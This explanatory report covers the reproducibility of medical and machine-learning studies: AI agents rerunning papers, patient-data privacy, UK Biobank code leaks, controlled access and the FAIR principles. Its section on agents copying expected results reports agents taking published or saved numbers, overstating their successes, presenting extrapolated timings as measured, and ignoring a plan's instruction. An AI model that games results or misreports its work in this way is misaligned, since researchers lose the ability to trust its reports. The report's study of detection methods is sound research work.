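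The most recent medical test used a newer model on a single study. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. They withheld the original paper and its working code from the agent. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it followed the researchers' plan.

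The simplest estimates were almost the same every time. In all 17 runs that finished, half of the eyes had reached good vision by 2.03 or 2.04 years. Patient selection was less accurate. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs included 5,794 eyes in the main analysis instead of 5,978, because the code used a strict inequality ("more than" instead of "at least"). With the researchers' plan, seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number.

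The plan also included an instruction for the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, with the reason. The agent included the number anyway in all eight finished runs. In the original analysis, eyes that could read five more letters on the chart at the start reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate. Four of the runs came within 0.01 of that figure, and the other four gave values between 1.22 and 1.26.

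None of these mistakes stopped the program or produced a warning. One run split the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised the C-index, the version of AUROC for survival times, from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader who saw only the output would have thought the model was better than the original. The same run got one effect backwards, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and the agent wrote a confident explanation for the wrong result.

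### AI agents that rerun machine-learning papers

Tests in machine learning more often supply the original code, so they are closer to the position of the student with the repository. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, by what their authors had released. For each paper, it set one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget, and ran each of four agents once.

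| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent has to train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent has to write it from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Only 24 of the 400 runs failed mainly because of software installation, while about three-quarters of the biomedical notebooks had failed on libraries that were missing or would not install. In 76 runs the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. In 63 it wrote the method itself without checking any part against the paper's numbers, in 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports a similar shift in another field. The best agent tested reproduced 53% of the claims, and agents often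 struggled to judge whether the existing outputs supported a claim.

The 41% is a poor guide to what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and in failed runs the agents stopped early, after using on average 29% of the available computing time. The study also had no human reruns for comparison, so some of the 76 near misses could come from differences in random seeds or hardware.

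In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), people reran the code. Five people, with help from AI, separately tried to reproduce each of 1,463 results from 36 prominent papers with public code from ICML 2026, another leading conference. They obtained numbers compatible with the paper for 1,029 results (70.3%). For 12.5% they ran the experiment and got an incompatible number, and for 12.7% they were stopped by missing files or dependencies, or by faulty code. The remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. This is probably the best measure of how often recent, well-regarded machine-learning code reproduces its results when skilled people run it, although it doesn't cover medical studies specifically.

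The agents attempted only the 1,029 confirmed results. An agent's result had to fall within a range based on the five human reruns. Suppose those reruns gave accuracies of 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The range would extend 2.776 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 4.8, on either side of the mean, which allows for uncertainty in the mean as well as variation in a new run. An agent that got 76 would succeed and one that got 75 would fail. If the five reruns were nearly identical, the range would still extend at least 1% of the mean on either side.

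Wang and colleagues then compared the authors' own code with a refined package that Claude Opus 5 had built from the paper and that code. The package contained repaired code, a recipe for installing the software, a script to launch each experiment, and a guide that recorded every decision. New agents that had not seen the package being built received one or the other.

| Model | Success with the original code | Success with the refined package |
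|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

One paper's released code for loading images gave all 10,000 test pictures the same label without any warning. Gemini's error score on that task was 8.898 with the original code and 2.288 with the repaired version. The paper reported 2.303. In a single round of testing, the package turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures.

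The 76.4% in Wang and colleagues' study is higher than the 41% in RECLAIM for at least two reasons. They used stronger models, and they tested only results that people had already reproduced. Neither group tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which would probably do better with the original code.

### Whether agents make documentation unnecessary

Researchers may see less reason to write instructions for their code if an agent can repair a broken repository. The best evidence that agents can do this comes from social science. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. For most tasks, the original code had given identical results in three manual runs, so a failure was very likely due to the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right.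 The archives had missing dependencies and hard-coded file paths, which Claude Code got past every time without help. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% right and produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues partly supports the same view. The refined package added 23.2 points for the weakest model and only 5.5 for the strongest, so the benefit may keep shrinking as models improve. But the benefit was larger under a stricter test with a narrower range (about 2.7 on either side in the example above, instead of 4.8). Opus 5 gained 10.3 points on that test, so good documentation still helped a strong model get closer to the right number.

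Some gaps also cannot be repaired by skill alone, because the information is missing. In one paper that Wang and colleagues studied, the learning rate (how far each training update moves the weights) was 0.0001 in the text but 0.001 in the code. An agent can try both and keep the one that reproduces the published number, but it is then choosing the analysis to fit the answer. In another paper, neither the text nor the code specified how to combine four measurements. Claude Sonnet 5 added them and reported 60, but the paper's figure of 15 was their average.

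Medical studies have many gaps of this kind. In the eye-disease test, Claude selected the right patients far more often once it had a detailed plan, and M4Bench found that most of the benefit of written procedures came from complete clinical rules. A model can work out that a library is missing, but it can't reliably tell whether the hospital's researchers counted a patient who stayed exactly 24 hours. Researchers can therefore probably spend less time on installation instructions, and they should spend more on recording their decisions about patients, units and missing values.

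Agents can also write much of that record. Opus 5 built the refined packages for about $140 per paper in model fees. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers build them before submitting a paper, when they can still check which of two conflicting settings is right. For the three Claude models, the savings would cover the cost only after 8 to 13 reruns.

Repairs to shared code should be recorded separately from the result. If an agent fixes the image labels and then matches the paper, the paper's number is probably right, but the released code is still wrong. Reporting only that the result "reproduced" would hide the error from the next person to download the code. The refined packages include a list of changes that separates fixes needed to make the code run from corrections to the analysis.

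### When agents copy the expected result

An agent that has the whole paper can report the published number without computing it, and nobody could tell from the number alone. Alizadeh and colleagues tested for this with ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing, where the right answer was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the data and code. When the researchers added the paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text. Over three runs of ten tasks, that is about 11 wrong answers for Claude Code and 3 for Codex, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Claude Code copied more even though it was better at running code. Having the paper slightly raised both agents' scores on the whole benchmark, so the overall score alone would not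 have revealed the copying.

Agents can also copy numbers from the repository, where authors often leave saved results. In nine of the 400 runs by Salunkhe and colleagues, the main fault was that the agent reported a number already in the released files. The agents' own reports were generally unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that checked the logs and outputs found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four agents, claimed 19 and had 27.

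Wang and colleagues had Codex check every matching result for copied, altered or substituted values. It rejected 330 of 3,473 matches (9.5%) from agents that had the original code, but only 39 of 3,859 (1.0%) from agents that had the refined package. Agents probably took shortcuts mostly when they could not get the real experiment to work, which is another reason to document code well. Some rejected values were not copied. In one case, agents timed a training step at 32.5 seconds on part of the data, scaled that up and reported 206 seconds as if they had measured it.

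A model may also have seen the paper during its training. To check this, Wu, Fu and colleagues asked Claude about the eye-disease study without giving it any files. It recalled the published cohort of 5,978 eyes and the ratio of 1.43, but its own analyses returned 5,794 eyes and, in one run, a ratio of 1.329, and it reported those figures. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed identifying details from their materials, Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers. Both agents also scored about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. Memory therefore seems a smaller problem than a copy of the paper in the agent's folder.

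Anyone who uses an agent to check a study can first remove the results from the text, as Li and colleagues did, and include some impossible tasks to test whether the agent reports that it cannot complete them. Dobbins and colleagues gave their agents abstracts that included the results, and repeated the abstracts when the agents asked for approval. Their 53.2% could therefore be too high, although the agents got many numbers wrong, which suggests that they did not simply copy the abstracts.

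A second AI agent can check the logs for invalid results, but it misses some. Two people reviewed 818 of the results from Wang and colleagues and found 39 invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24.

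## Why code and patient data are withheld, and what can be released instead

Researchers usually withhold patient data because of privacy law or because a hospital controls the records. They have less reason to withhold code, and mostly do so because preparing it for release takes work that does little for their careers. Companies also keep code and models secret to protect their products. Researchers can still nearly always release something that lets others check part of the work, and approved outsiders can sometimes rerun the full analysis on the real records.

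### Privacy law and consent

Researchers typically give patient privacy as their main reason for withholding data, according to Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019) in *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*. They have legal reasons to be cautious. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach can cost an organisation €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals can do with identifiable records.

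The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and HIPAA lets hospitals release records once they have removed the identifying details. But Celi and colleagues note that the GDPR leaves a lot of room for argument about when data count as anonymous. Refusing to share is therefore safer for a hospital, which could face a large fine for misjudging whether data are anonymous but usually faces none for withholding them.

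Deleting names does not make a record anonymous. Suppose the fictional hospital removes names and addresses from its 10,000 intensive-care records but keeps each patient's sex, age in years and week of admission. With two sexes, 50 ages and 520 weeks, there are 52,000 possible combinations. If patients are spread evenly across them, about four in five will have a combination no one else shares. A neighbour who knows those three facts could find the patient's record and read the diagnoses. If the hospital gives only the year of admission, there are 1,000 combinations with about ten patients in each, but researchers can no longer study week-to-week changes.

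Surveys give conflicting results on whether patients would object to sharing their data. Celi and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of people in clinical trials, 93% of whom were willing to let scientists use their trial data. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 89% of patients opposed to "secondary use", meaning use for something other than the original purpose, but do not describe who was surveyed or what they were asked. People in trials have already volunteered for research, so they are probably more willing than most hospital patients. In studies of past records, researchers often do not ask the patients, and an ethics committee decides on their behalf.

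### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

Hospital ownership and commercial secrecy both came up in a well-known argument in the journal *Nature*. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a system that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays) and reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release their training code because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", but they said their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with public software.

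That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, replied that the description was not detailed enough. The system combined three neural networks, and their reply listed six training settings for each. Of the 16 entries that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The original paper gave the learning rate for only one of the three networks. It also left out the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters training images, such as by rotating them, to create more variety. Such omissions can matter a great deal. In the pathology experiment by Afzaal and colleagues, accuracy varied widely between training settings.

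Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that some data have to stay private, and suggested several ways round the problem:

- Google could release the code even if nobody outside could run it as it stood, with a small artificial or public dataset to show how it worked.
- It could release the trained model, using privacy techniques if necessary.
- It could publish the model's prediction for each patient alongside the correct answer, so that others could redo the statistics.
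- If the data could not be public, a few independent, highly trained investigators could have access to verify the analysis.

They wrote that privacy concerns should not distract from the requirement to release code. In their view, the paper amounted to promoting a closed technology without the key materials.

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published an addendum with the missing settings and more detail on augmentation. The addendum was an improvement, but it also confirmed that the original description had been incomplete. They pointed out that any researcher could apply to use their largest data source, the British mammogram collection OPTIMAM. Another group had already published results on it. This weakens Wu and colleagues' claim that results like Google's are nearly impossible to verify because the data are private.

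| Item | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| Training settings and augmentation | Published in the addendum |
| British mammograms | Available on application |
| American mammograms | Closed |
| Training code | Closed |
| Trained model | Closed |

The case for withholding the American mammograms is strong. They came from a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with one trusted partner, and Google could not pass on data it did not own. The board had weighed the risk of sharing them with Google, which is much smaller than the risk of releasing them publicly.

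The case for keeping the code closed is weaker. McKinney and colleagues argued that most of their work built on public software, and that the rest, which loaded data and coordinated Google's computers, had "scant scientific value". But mistakes, including data leakage, are common in code that loads and prepares data, and readers cannot judge the code's value without seeing it.

Google gave four reasons for not releasing the model. Regulators often treat such software as a medical device, so people might misuse an unapproved version. Nobody had settled who would be liable for harm. Companies need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it. The weights might reveal something about the patients in the training data. The first two reasons concern use in clinics, and Google could have reduced those risks with a research-only licence. The commercial reason is honest and probably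 hard to overcome without a rule requiring release. It explains why a company would keep a model closed, but it gives readers no reason to trust the published result.

The reply did not take up the suggestion to publish predictions. For the fictional hospital, that would mean a table listing the predicted risk for each of 2,000 test patients and whether the patient died. Anyone could use it to recompute the AUROC and check whether patients with a predicted risk of 20% died about 20% of the time.

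The authors of the reply were Google employees who owned its stock, and several of the critics had declared ties to other medical companies.

### Work, embarrassment and competition

Celi and colleagues say little code is shared because "effort outweighs reward". They list three familiar excuses: people might find bugs, the code is not clean enough, and helping users would take too much time. They took these from two essays on code sharing, so the list does not show how common each excuse is. They see some truth in all three but think researchers should share their code anyway.

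Untidy code is still useful because readers can see which patients the researchers excluded. Tidying code also takes researchers less work now, because AI models can do much of it, as in the test by Wang and colleagues. Researchers can also state that they offer no support for the code.

Researchers' fear that sharing code will expose their errors is harder to answer, because it is reasonable from their point of view. A researcher who publishes code with a mistake in it may have to correct the paper, and could probably avoid this by keeping the code private. But the hidden mistake can then harm patients, if doctors use the faulty model, and other researchers who build on it. Haibe-Kains and colleagues add that preparing work for others to reproduce can reveal problems before publication, when they are easiest to fix.

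Competition is another reason researchers withhold code and data. Celi and colleagues cite a 2006 national survey in which young scientists who saw their field as especially competitive were more likely to withhold data. Wu and colleagues blame the pressure to "publish or perish", since documentation takes time away from the next paper.

Some researchers will share their code publicly if asked. Celi and colleagues edited a collection of papers on machine learning in health and refused to accept intellectual property as a reason for keeping code closed. They received over 100 submissions, and several authors who had first written "available upon request" replaced that with a link to a public repository. The editors had announced the rule in advance, though, so researchers who strongly objected probably submitted elsewhere.

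"Available on request" is a popular compromise because it postpones the work until somebody asks, and often nobody does. Requests often fail, too. In the studies that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed, which differed too much to combine into one estimate, overall success ranged from 0% to 37% for data and from 0% to 23% for code. The ranges also varied with what the article had promised:

| Statement in the article | Requests for data that succeeded | Requests for code that succeeded |
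|---|---|---|
| Available on request | 0% to 100% (7 studies) | 0% to 43% (4 studies) |
| No statement | 0% to 30% (7 studies) | 0% to 12% (3 studies) |
| Not available | 0% (2 studies) | not given |

The 100% probably comes from a handful of requests.

### Whether sharing earns more citations

Researchers might be more willing to share if it helped their careers. Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither.

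This is a correlation, and any of several other factors could produce it even if nobody downloaded the code. Sharing is more common in health AI conference papers than in journal papers, and conference papers may also be cited more because machine-learning researchers publish and cite quickly. Papers that use a famous dataset such as MIMIC have a ready audience among its other users. Well-funded teams can afford to prepare code and to do work that attracts attention, and researchers may be more willing to show the code behind their best papers.

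Some of the effect could still be real, because other researchers can build on code they can run and would then cite the paper. Measuring this would require comparing similar papers from the same venue and year, or ideally asking a random half of authors to share. Wu and colleagues use the word "correlates". They add that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap so much that an individual academic may not notice a difference, so a team that publishes its intensive-care code should not expect its citations to double.

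### Patient records inside published code

Wu and colleagues write that sharing code "generally poses no privacy risks", and Celi and colleagues make a similar claim with a few exceptions. This is true of the code itself, but a repository can contain much more than code.

Researchers who share code can accidentally release health data with it. This has happened with UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information on half a million British volunteers that more than 20,000 scientists have had approval to use. In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that some of these scientists had exposed participants' data online. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, confirmed in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that a small proportion of researchers had unintentionally published de-identified records along with their code. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, and it found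 more as journals encouraged more researchers to share code.

Shared code can reveal patient data in several ways. If a researcher displays the first five rows of a table in a notebook, the saved output will contain five patients' records. A cleaning script may include a patient number in a line that deletes a faulty record. Repositories also keep old versions of every file, so deleted data remains in the history unless someone removes it there too.

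In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, the privacy researcher Cynddl (2026) counted 110 legal notices that UK Biobank had sent to GitHub by 23 April 2026, asking it to take down material from 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. The count leaves out repositories that researchers cleaned up when asked, and a notice does not prove that a repository contained real records. The 170 developers are also few compared with UK Biobank's 20,000 approved scientists.

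UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health-service numbers before it releases data, but *The Guardian* still found one participant's record by matching it with health details she had given the newspaper. Collins argues that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had volunteered the information, and that UK Biobank has no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. He is right about her case, but a relative or an employer may know similar details without the person's help, and Collins accepts that the risk can never be completely removed.

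UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers since 30 April 2026 to run a checking tool on new files before posting them to GitHub. It also required them to search their old repositories and register their accounts on code-sharing sites. Automated software scans GitHub and similar sites every day, including the history of each file, for signs of participant data, such as participant numbers. Researchers who break the rules risk a permanent ban.

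UK Biobank encourages researchers to publish their code. Privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold code, because researchers can check it for patient data before release. Clearing a notebook's output takes seconds, and scanning for patient numbers takes little longer.

### What trained models can reveal

Releasing a model's weights is riskier than releasing its code because the weights are derived from patient data. A model tends to make more confident predictions for patients it trained on than for new ones. An attacker who already has someone's record can run the model on it and guess from the prediction's confidence whether that person was in the training data. If all the training patients had HIV, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis. With some models, attackers can also recover parts of the training records, especially from language models, which can repeat passages of their training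 text.

Attacks tend to work better on large models trained on few patients, which can store unusual details of individual records. A regression with ten weights trained on 8,000 patients can store little of this detail. Models built on text need particular care. Celi and colleagues warn about word embeddings, which represent each word in a set of documents as a list of numbers. If the documents are patients' notes, the list of words alone could include a rare surname.

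One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single patient has much influence on the result. In its strict form, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the researchers choose. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person was in the training data, seeing the model can raise that to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, or about 73% when ε is 1. Smaller values protect patients better but need more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed the technique for Google's model, but McKinney and colleagues replied that ways to protect such models were still being researched.

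Some data owners now prohibit the release of model weights. *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), bars researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories, or the weights of those models. The ban does not mention ordinary prediction models such as the intensive-care example.

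### What each kind of release lets others check

The choice is wider than publishing everything or nothing. For the intensive-care study, the researchers could choose any of these, and could combine several.

| What outsiders get | What they can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | How the researchers chose patients and whether the method has visible mistakes | Whether the code gives 0.85 |
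| Code with synthetic records | The same, and whether the code runs | Whether the code gives 0.85 |
| Predictions and outcomes for the test patients | Whether 0.85 follows from the predictions | How the researchers made the predictions |
| Weights and the code that applies them | How the model does on their own patients | Whether training was sound |
| Real records under controlled access | Everything, if they also have the code | Little, but only approved people can check |
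| Real records in a secure environment | Everything that the environment's software and computers can handle | Anything that needs other tools |
| A chance to send code to the hospital | Whether the code gives 0.85 | Individual records that might explain a strange result |

### Controlled access

Under controlled access, only approved users who accept set conditions can get the data. MIMIC is the usual example. An applicant creates an account on the PhysioNet website, fills in personal details and uploads a certificate from a training course on research with human subjects. According to Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*, students and postdoctoral researchers also name their supervisor as a reference, and approval may take several business days. The applicant then signs an agreement for the particular dataset and can download it.

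The agreement, published by PhysioNet, has ten short terms. Users promise not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, to keep the data secure and to use it only for lawful research. They must report any information they find that might identify a patient. Their obligations continue after the agreement ends. A researcher who runs a company's AI agent on MIMIC therefore has to make sure the records do not reach anyone who has not signed.

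The rules also affect small files that researchers might not think of as data. A list of which patients were in the training and test sets makes a study much easier to reproduce, but its patient numbers come from a protected source. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* describes how the project handles this for 800,035 heart recordings from 161,352 patients. The project publishes instructions for dividing the patients but leaves out the patient numbers. Anyone with approved access to the data can follow the instructions on their own copy and get the same groups.

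Controlled access lets outside researchers rerun a study in full, which is why so many reproducibility studies use MIMIC. But PhysioNet has little control over a copy of the data once a user has downloaded it.

### Secure research environments

A secure research environment keeps the records on a computer system that the data's owner controls. Approved researchers log in, analyse the data there and take out only their results.

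UK Biobank has moved from downloads to this arrangement. When it opened its data to researchers in 2012, it sent them copies. It launched a cloud platform in 2021 and now makes new data available only there, with a few exceptions. Researchers must delete their old copies when their projects end, and the last of those projects will finish early in 2027. UK Biobank is building an automated check to stop participants' data from leaving the platform, and will not release coded records from family doctors until that check is in place.

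Copies of patient data are difficult to recall once they leave the custodian's control. In April 2026, it was reported that de-identified UK Biobank data were being offered on overseas commercial websites. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue for as long as researchers use the data, because approving them in advance and then trusting them is not enough. Inoue adds that technical measures such as secure environments and logs of user activity need an institution that is accountable for what happens to the data.

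A secure environment can make results easier to reproduce, since two teams on the same platform can use the same software and hardware, which removes some of the differences that arise when a model is trained on another machine. But a checker needs approval first, and the platform may lack the graphics processors or software versions that the original team used elsewhere. Trained weights are difficult to handle because researchers want to take them out of the environment, but they might contain traces of patient data.

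### Synthetic data

Synthetic records are artificial ones that resemble real patients. They let anyone run the code without seeing a real person's data.

A child-psychiatry study from October 2026 shows what a small hospital team can release while withholding patient records. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) used the notes with which doctors at a Turkish university hospital had referred 656 young patients to psychiatrists. Their models predicted six decisions the psychiatrists later made, such as whether to change a patient's medication. Referral notes about children's mental health are very sensitive, and the researchers did not release any patient's record. They published their analysis code, model specifications, summary results, synthetic example data and a data dictionary that explains each variable.

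They also published the guide they used to turn psychiatrists' written responses into scores. A second psychiatrist applied the guide to 150 cases without seeing the first one's scores, and the two agreed exactly on 92.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of decision. Another hospital could therefore probably use it to repeat the study on its own patients.

With these materials, a reader can check the researchers' claim that the code keeps identical referral notes from appearing in both the training and test data. The reader can also run the code on the example data, but can't confirm any of the published scores. The researchers combined the hospital's departments into 17 categories and summarised their reasons, but withheld the original department names to protect staff and the institution, so a reader can't see exactly how the departments were grouped.

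Synthetic data cannot confirm a model's performance, because the score depends on how the artificial records were made. Suppose the fictional hospital generates 10,000 artificial patients with the correct average age, blood pressure and death rate, but draws each value separately. Age will then have no connection with death, and a model trained on these records will have an AUROC of about 0.5 even though the code works perfectly.

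A more elaborate generator that learns from the real records can preserve such connections, but it may copy parts of those records, which brings back the privacy problem. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to generate synthetic data only from published summary statistics or simulations that don't need individual records. It forbids shuffling the participant numbers on real records and calling the result synthetic. Wu and colleagues add that synthetic data often leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments, so a model that does well on them may fail on real patients.

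### Sending the code to the data

If patient records cannot leave the hospital, a second team can send its code there for someone at the hospital to run, and only the results come back. An independent person at the fictional hospital could rerun the original code and report whether it gives 0.85. The original team could also send its model to other hospitals for testing on their patients, which is easier if all the hospitals store their records in a common format such as OMOP.

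Results can still leak information if outsiders ask too many questions. If a program reports 31 deaths among 200 patients, then 30 when one patient is left out, that patient died. Hospitals can limit the number of questions, refuse to report on very small groups, or add noise, as in differential privacy. Also, if the program stops with an error or returns an unexpected result, the person who wrote it cannot look at the records to find out why and has to rely on hospital staff, who may have little time.

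### Access rules in Europe and the United States

heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force* reports that the European Union's law on the data space adopts the principle of bringing questions to the data. Researchers will apply to an official body in a member state for access to health records, and a network called HealthData@EU will connect the countries.

The law is in force, but its chapter on research and other secondary uses will not apply until 26 March 2029, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *EHDS implementation*. Genomic data will follow in 2031, and countries outside the EU will be able to join the network in 2034, according to the law firm Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025). The European Commission published draft technical rules for the network on 1 September 2026 and took comments until 29 September, according to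 Europalov's Norwegian legal notice, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*. For now, researchers in Europe still depend on national rules and agreements with individual hospitals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now bars users in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories, Pitt Digital reports, so researchers in those countries cannot check studies that rely on the repositories. Since 25 February 2026, NIH has also required the repositories to meet further standards on security, data submission and transparency.

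In December 2025, NIH proposed a single policy on which types of data need controlled access and invited comments until 18 March 2026 (NIH, 2025). The draft covers health information, facial images and individual records from clinical trials, among other types, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*. Under such a policy, a team that shared intensive-care records through NIH would have to vet anyone who requested them, even if the names had been removed.

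The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) warned in its comments on the draft that rigid security standards would burden institutions with few resources. It also asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. Without suitable software and computing power there, approved researchers could read the records but might not be able to retrain the model.

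## The FAIR principles for data, software and models

The FAIR principles are fifteen guidelines for storing and describing research data so that other people can reuse them. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Interoperable data work with other datasets and other people's software. A hospital can follow the principles without making its patients' records public. Researchers adapted the principles for software in 2022 and are still developing a version for machine-learning models.

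### Why the principles emphasise machines

*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) was the first formal publication of the principles. Its 53 authors came from universities, companies, funders and publishers. Participants at a 2014 workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands, drafted the principles, and a group from FORCE11, a community concerned with scholarly communication, refined them.

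Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to make research data easier to find and reuse. A researcher with data on how a disease-causing organism processes its genes during infection, for example, may want to compare them with similar data, but no specialised archive exists for data of this kind. The researcher has to work out which general repositories might hold some, whether their search tools can filter by species, whether the file formats match and whether the licence allows reuse. This can take specialists weeks or months. Wilkinson and colleagues blamed careless description and storage of data, not a lack of technology.

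Earlier guidance on data was mostly written for human readers. People can usually tell from context what a web page is about, but they cannot look through millions of datasets. Software can search that many, but in 2016 it was poor at interpreting context. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore wanted a program that finds an unfamiliar dataset to be able to identify what it is, judge whether it is useful, check whether the licence and patients' consent allow the intended use, and act accordingly. A program looking for data to test the intensive-care model would have to recognise a table of intensive-care stays, check that it includes first-day measurements and survival, and determine that only approved researchers may use it. It could then tell its user how to apply.

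### The fifteen principles applied to the intensive-care records

Much of FAIR concerns metadata, the information that describes a dataset, such as who collected it and what each column means. The table describes each principle and what the fictional hospital would do to apply it to its 10,000 records.

| Principle | Requirement | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | A globally unique, permanent identifier | Get a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the dataset's web page |
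| F2 | Rich metadata | Describe the patients, the period, the measurements and the outcome |
| F3 | The identifier appears in the metadata | Put the DOI in the description, so that any copy of it leads back to the records |
| F4 | An entry in a searchable index | Register the description in a catalogue that researchers use |
| A1 | Retrieval by identifier, using a standard protocol | Make sure the DOI leads to a working page |
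| A1.1 | An open, free protocol that anyone can implement | Use the ordinary web protocol |
| A1.2 | A protocol that allows login and approval where necessary | Put the records behind a login for approved researchers |
| A2 | Metadata that remain when the data are gone | Keep the description online if the hospital withdraws the records |
| I1 | A formal, shared language for representing knowledge | Publish column names, types and meanings in a standard machine-readable format |
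| I2 | Vocabularies that are themselves FAIR | Use published codes for diagnoses and laboratory tests, not the hospital's own |
| I3 | References that state how datasets are related | State that a set of chest X-rays covers the same patients |
| R1 | Many accurate and relevant details | Give units, known gaps and how staff took the measurements |
| R1.1 | A clear licence | State who may use the records and for what |
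| R1.2 | Detailed provenance | List the hospital systems the records came from and every later change |
| R1.3 | The field's own standards | Store the records in a common format such as OMOP or MEDS |

GO FAIR, an organisation that promotes the principles, considers F1 arguably the most important, because the others are hard to achieve without a permanent identifier. F1 is also one of the easiest to satisfy, since many repositories assign identifiers automatically. An ordinary link to the hospital's website would not satisfy it, because the link could break if the hospital reorganised the site.

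Accessible data need not be open. Because A1.2 allows a login and an approval step, the hospital could satisfy all fifteen principles while giving the records only to researchers it had approved. For sensitive personal data, Wilkinson and colleagues write that publishing rich metadata, with clear rules for requesting access, provides a high degree of FAIRness even when the data themselves are not FAIR. *Workflow for health-related and brain data lifecycle* also notes that not all data have to be strictly open.

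However, the principles do not limit how hard it can be to get approval to use a dataset. A hospital could publish an excellent description of its data and clear application rules, refuse every applicant, and still do well on a FAIR assessment. A high FAIR score is therefore weak evidence that a second team could rerun a study.

A2 matters most when data have to be withdrawn. For example, if the hospital discovers that its records identify some patients, it will have to take the records down. If the description stays online, readers of the original paper could still see what kinds of patients and measurements the model learned from, and another hospital could assemble a similar dataset. Dataverse, repository software that Wilkinson and colleagues give as an example, already keeps descriptions public even after somebody restricts or removes the data.

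I1 is probably less important than it was in 2016, because language models can now read descriptions written for people. The coding agents in the M4Bench test, for example, gained most from clinical rules written in plain language. A hospital with limited time would do better to write a thorough description than to translate a sparse one into a formal language. Formal descriptions still take less computation to search when there are thousands of datasets.

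### FAIR software

Wilkinson and colleagues intended the principles to cover algorithms, tools and workflows as well as data. Unlike data, software is executed, depends on other software and keeps changing after publication, which made the principles difficult to apply to it. A working group convened by three research organisations therefore wrote a separate version, the FAIR Principles for Research Software (FAIR4RS), which Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues (2022) present in *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software*.

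FAIR4RS has 17 principles. Most resemble the original FAIR principles, but each version of the software needs its own identifier. Suppose the hospital's code gave the published AUROC of 0.85 in June, but 0.83 after a colleague fixed a mistake in September. A reader who downloads the latest code will get 0.83, and needs an identifier for the June version to find out why. Separate parts of the software, such as the script that selects patients, can have their own identifiers too. The software also needs references to the other software it uses, which for most medical studies means a list of dependencies.

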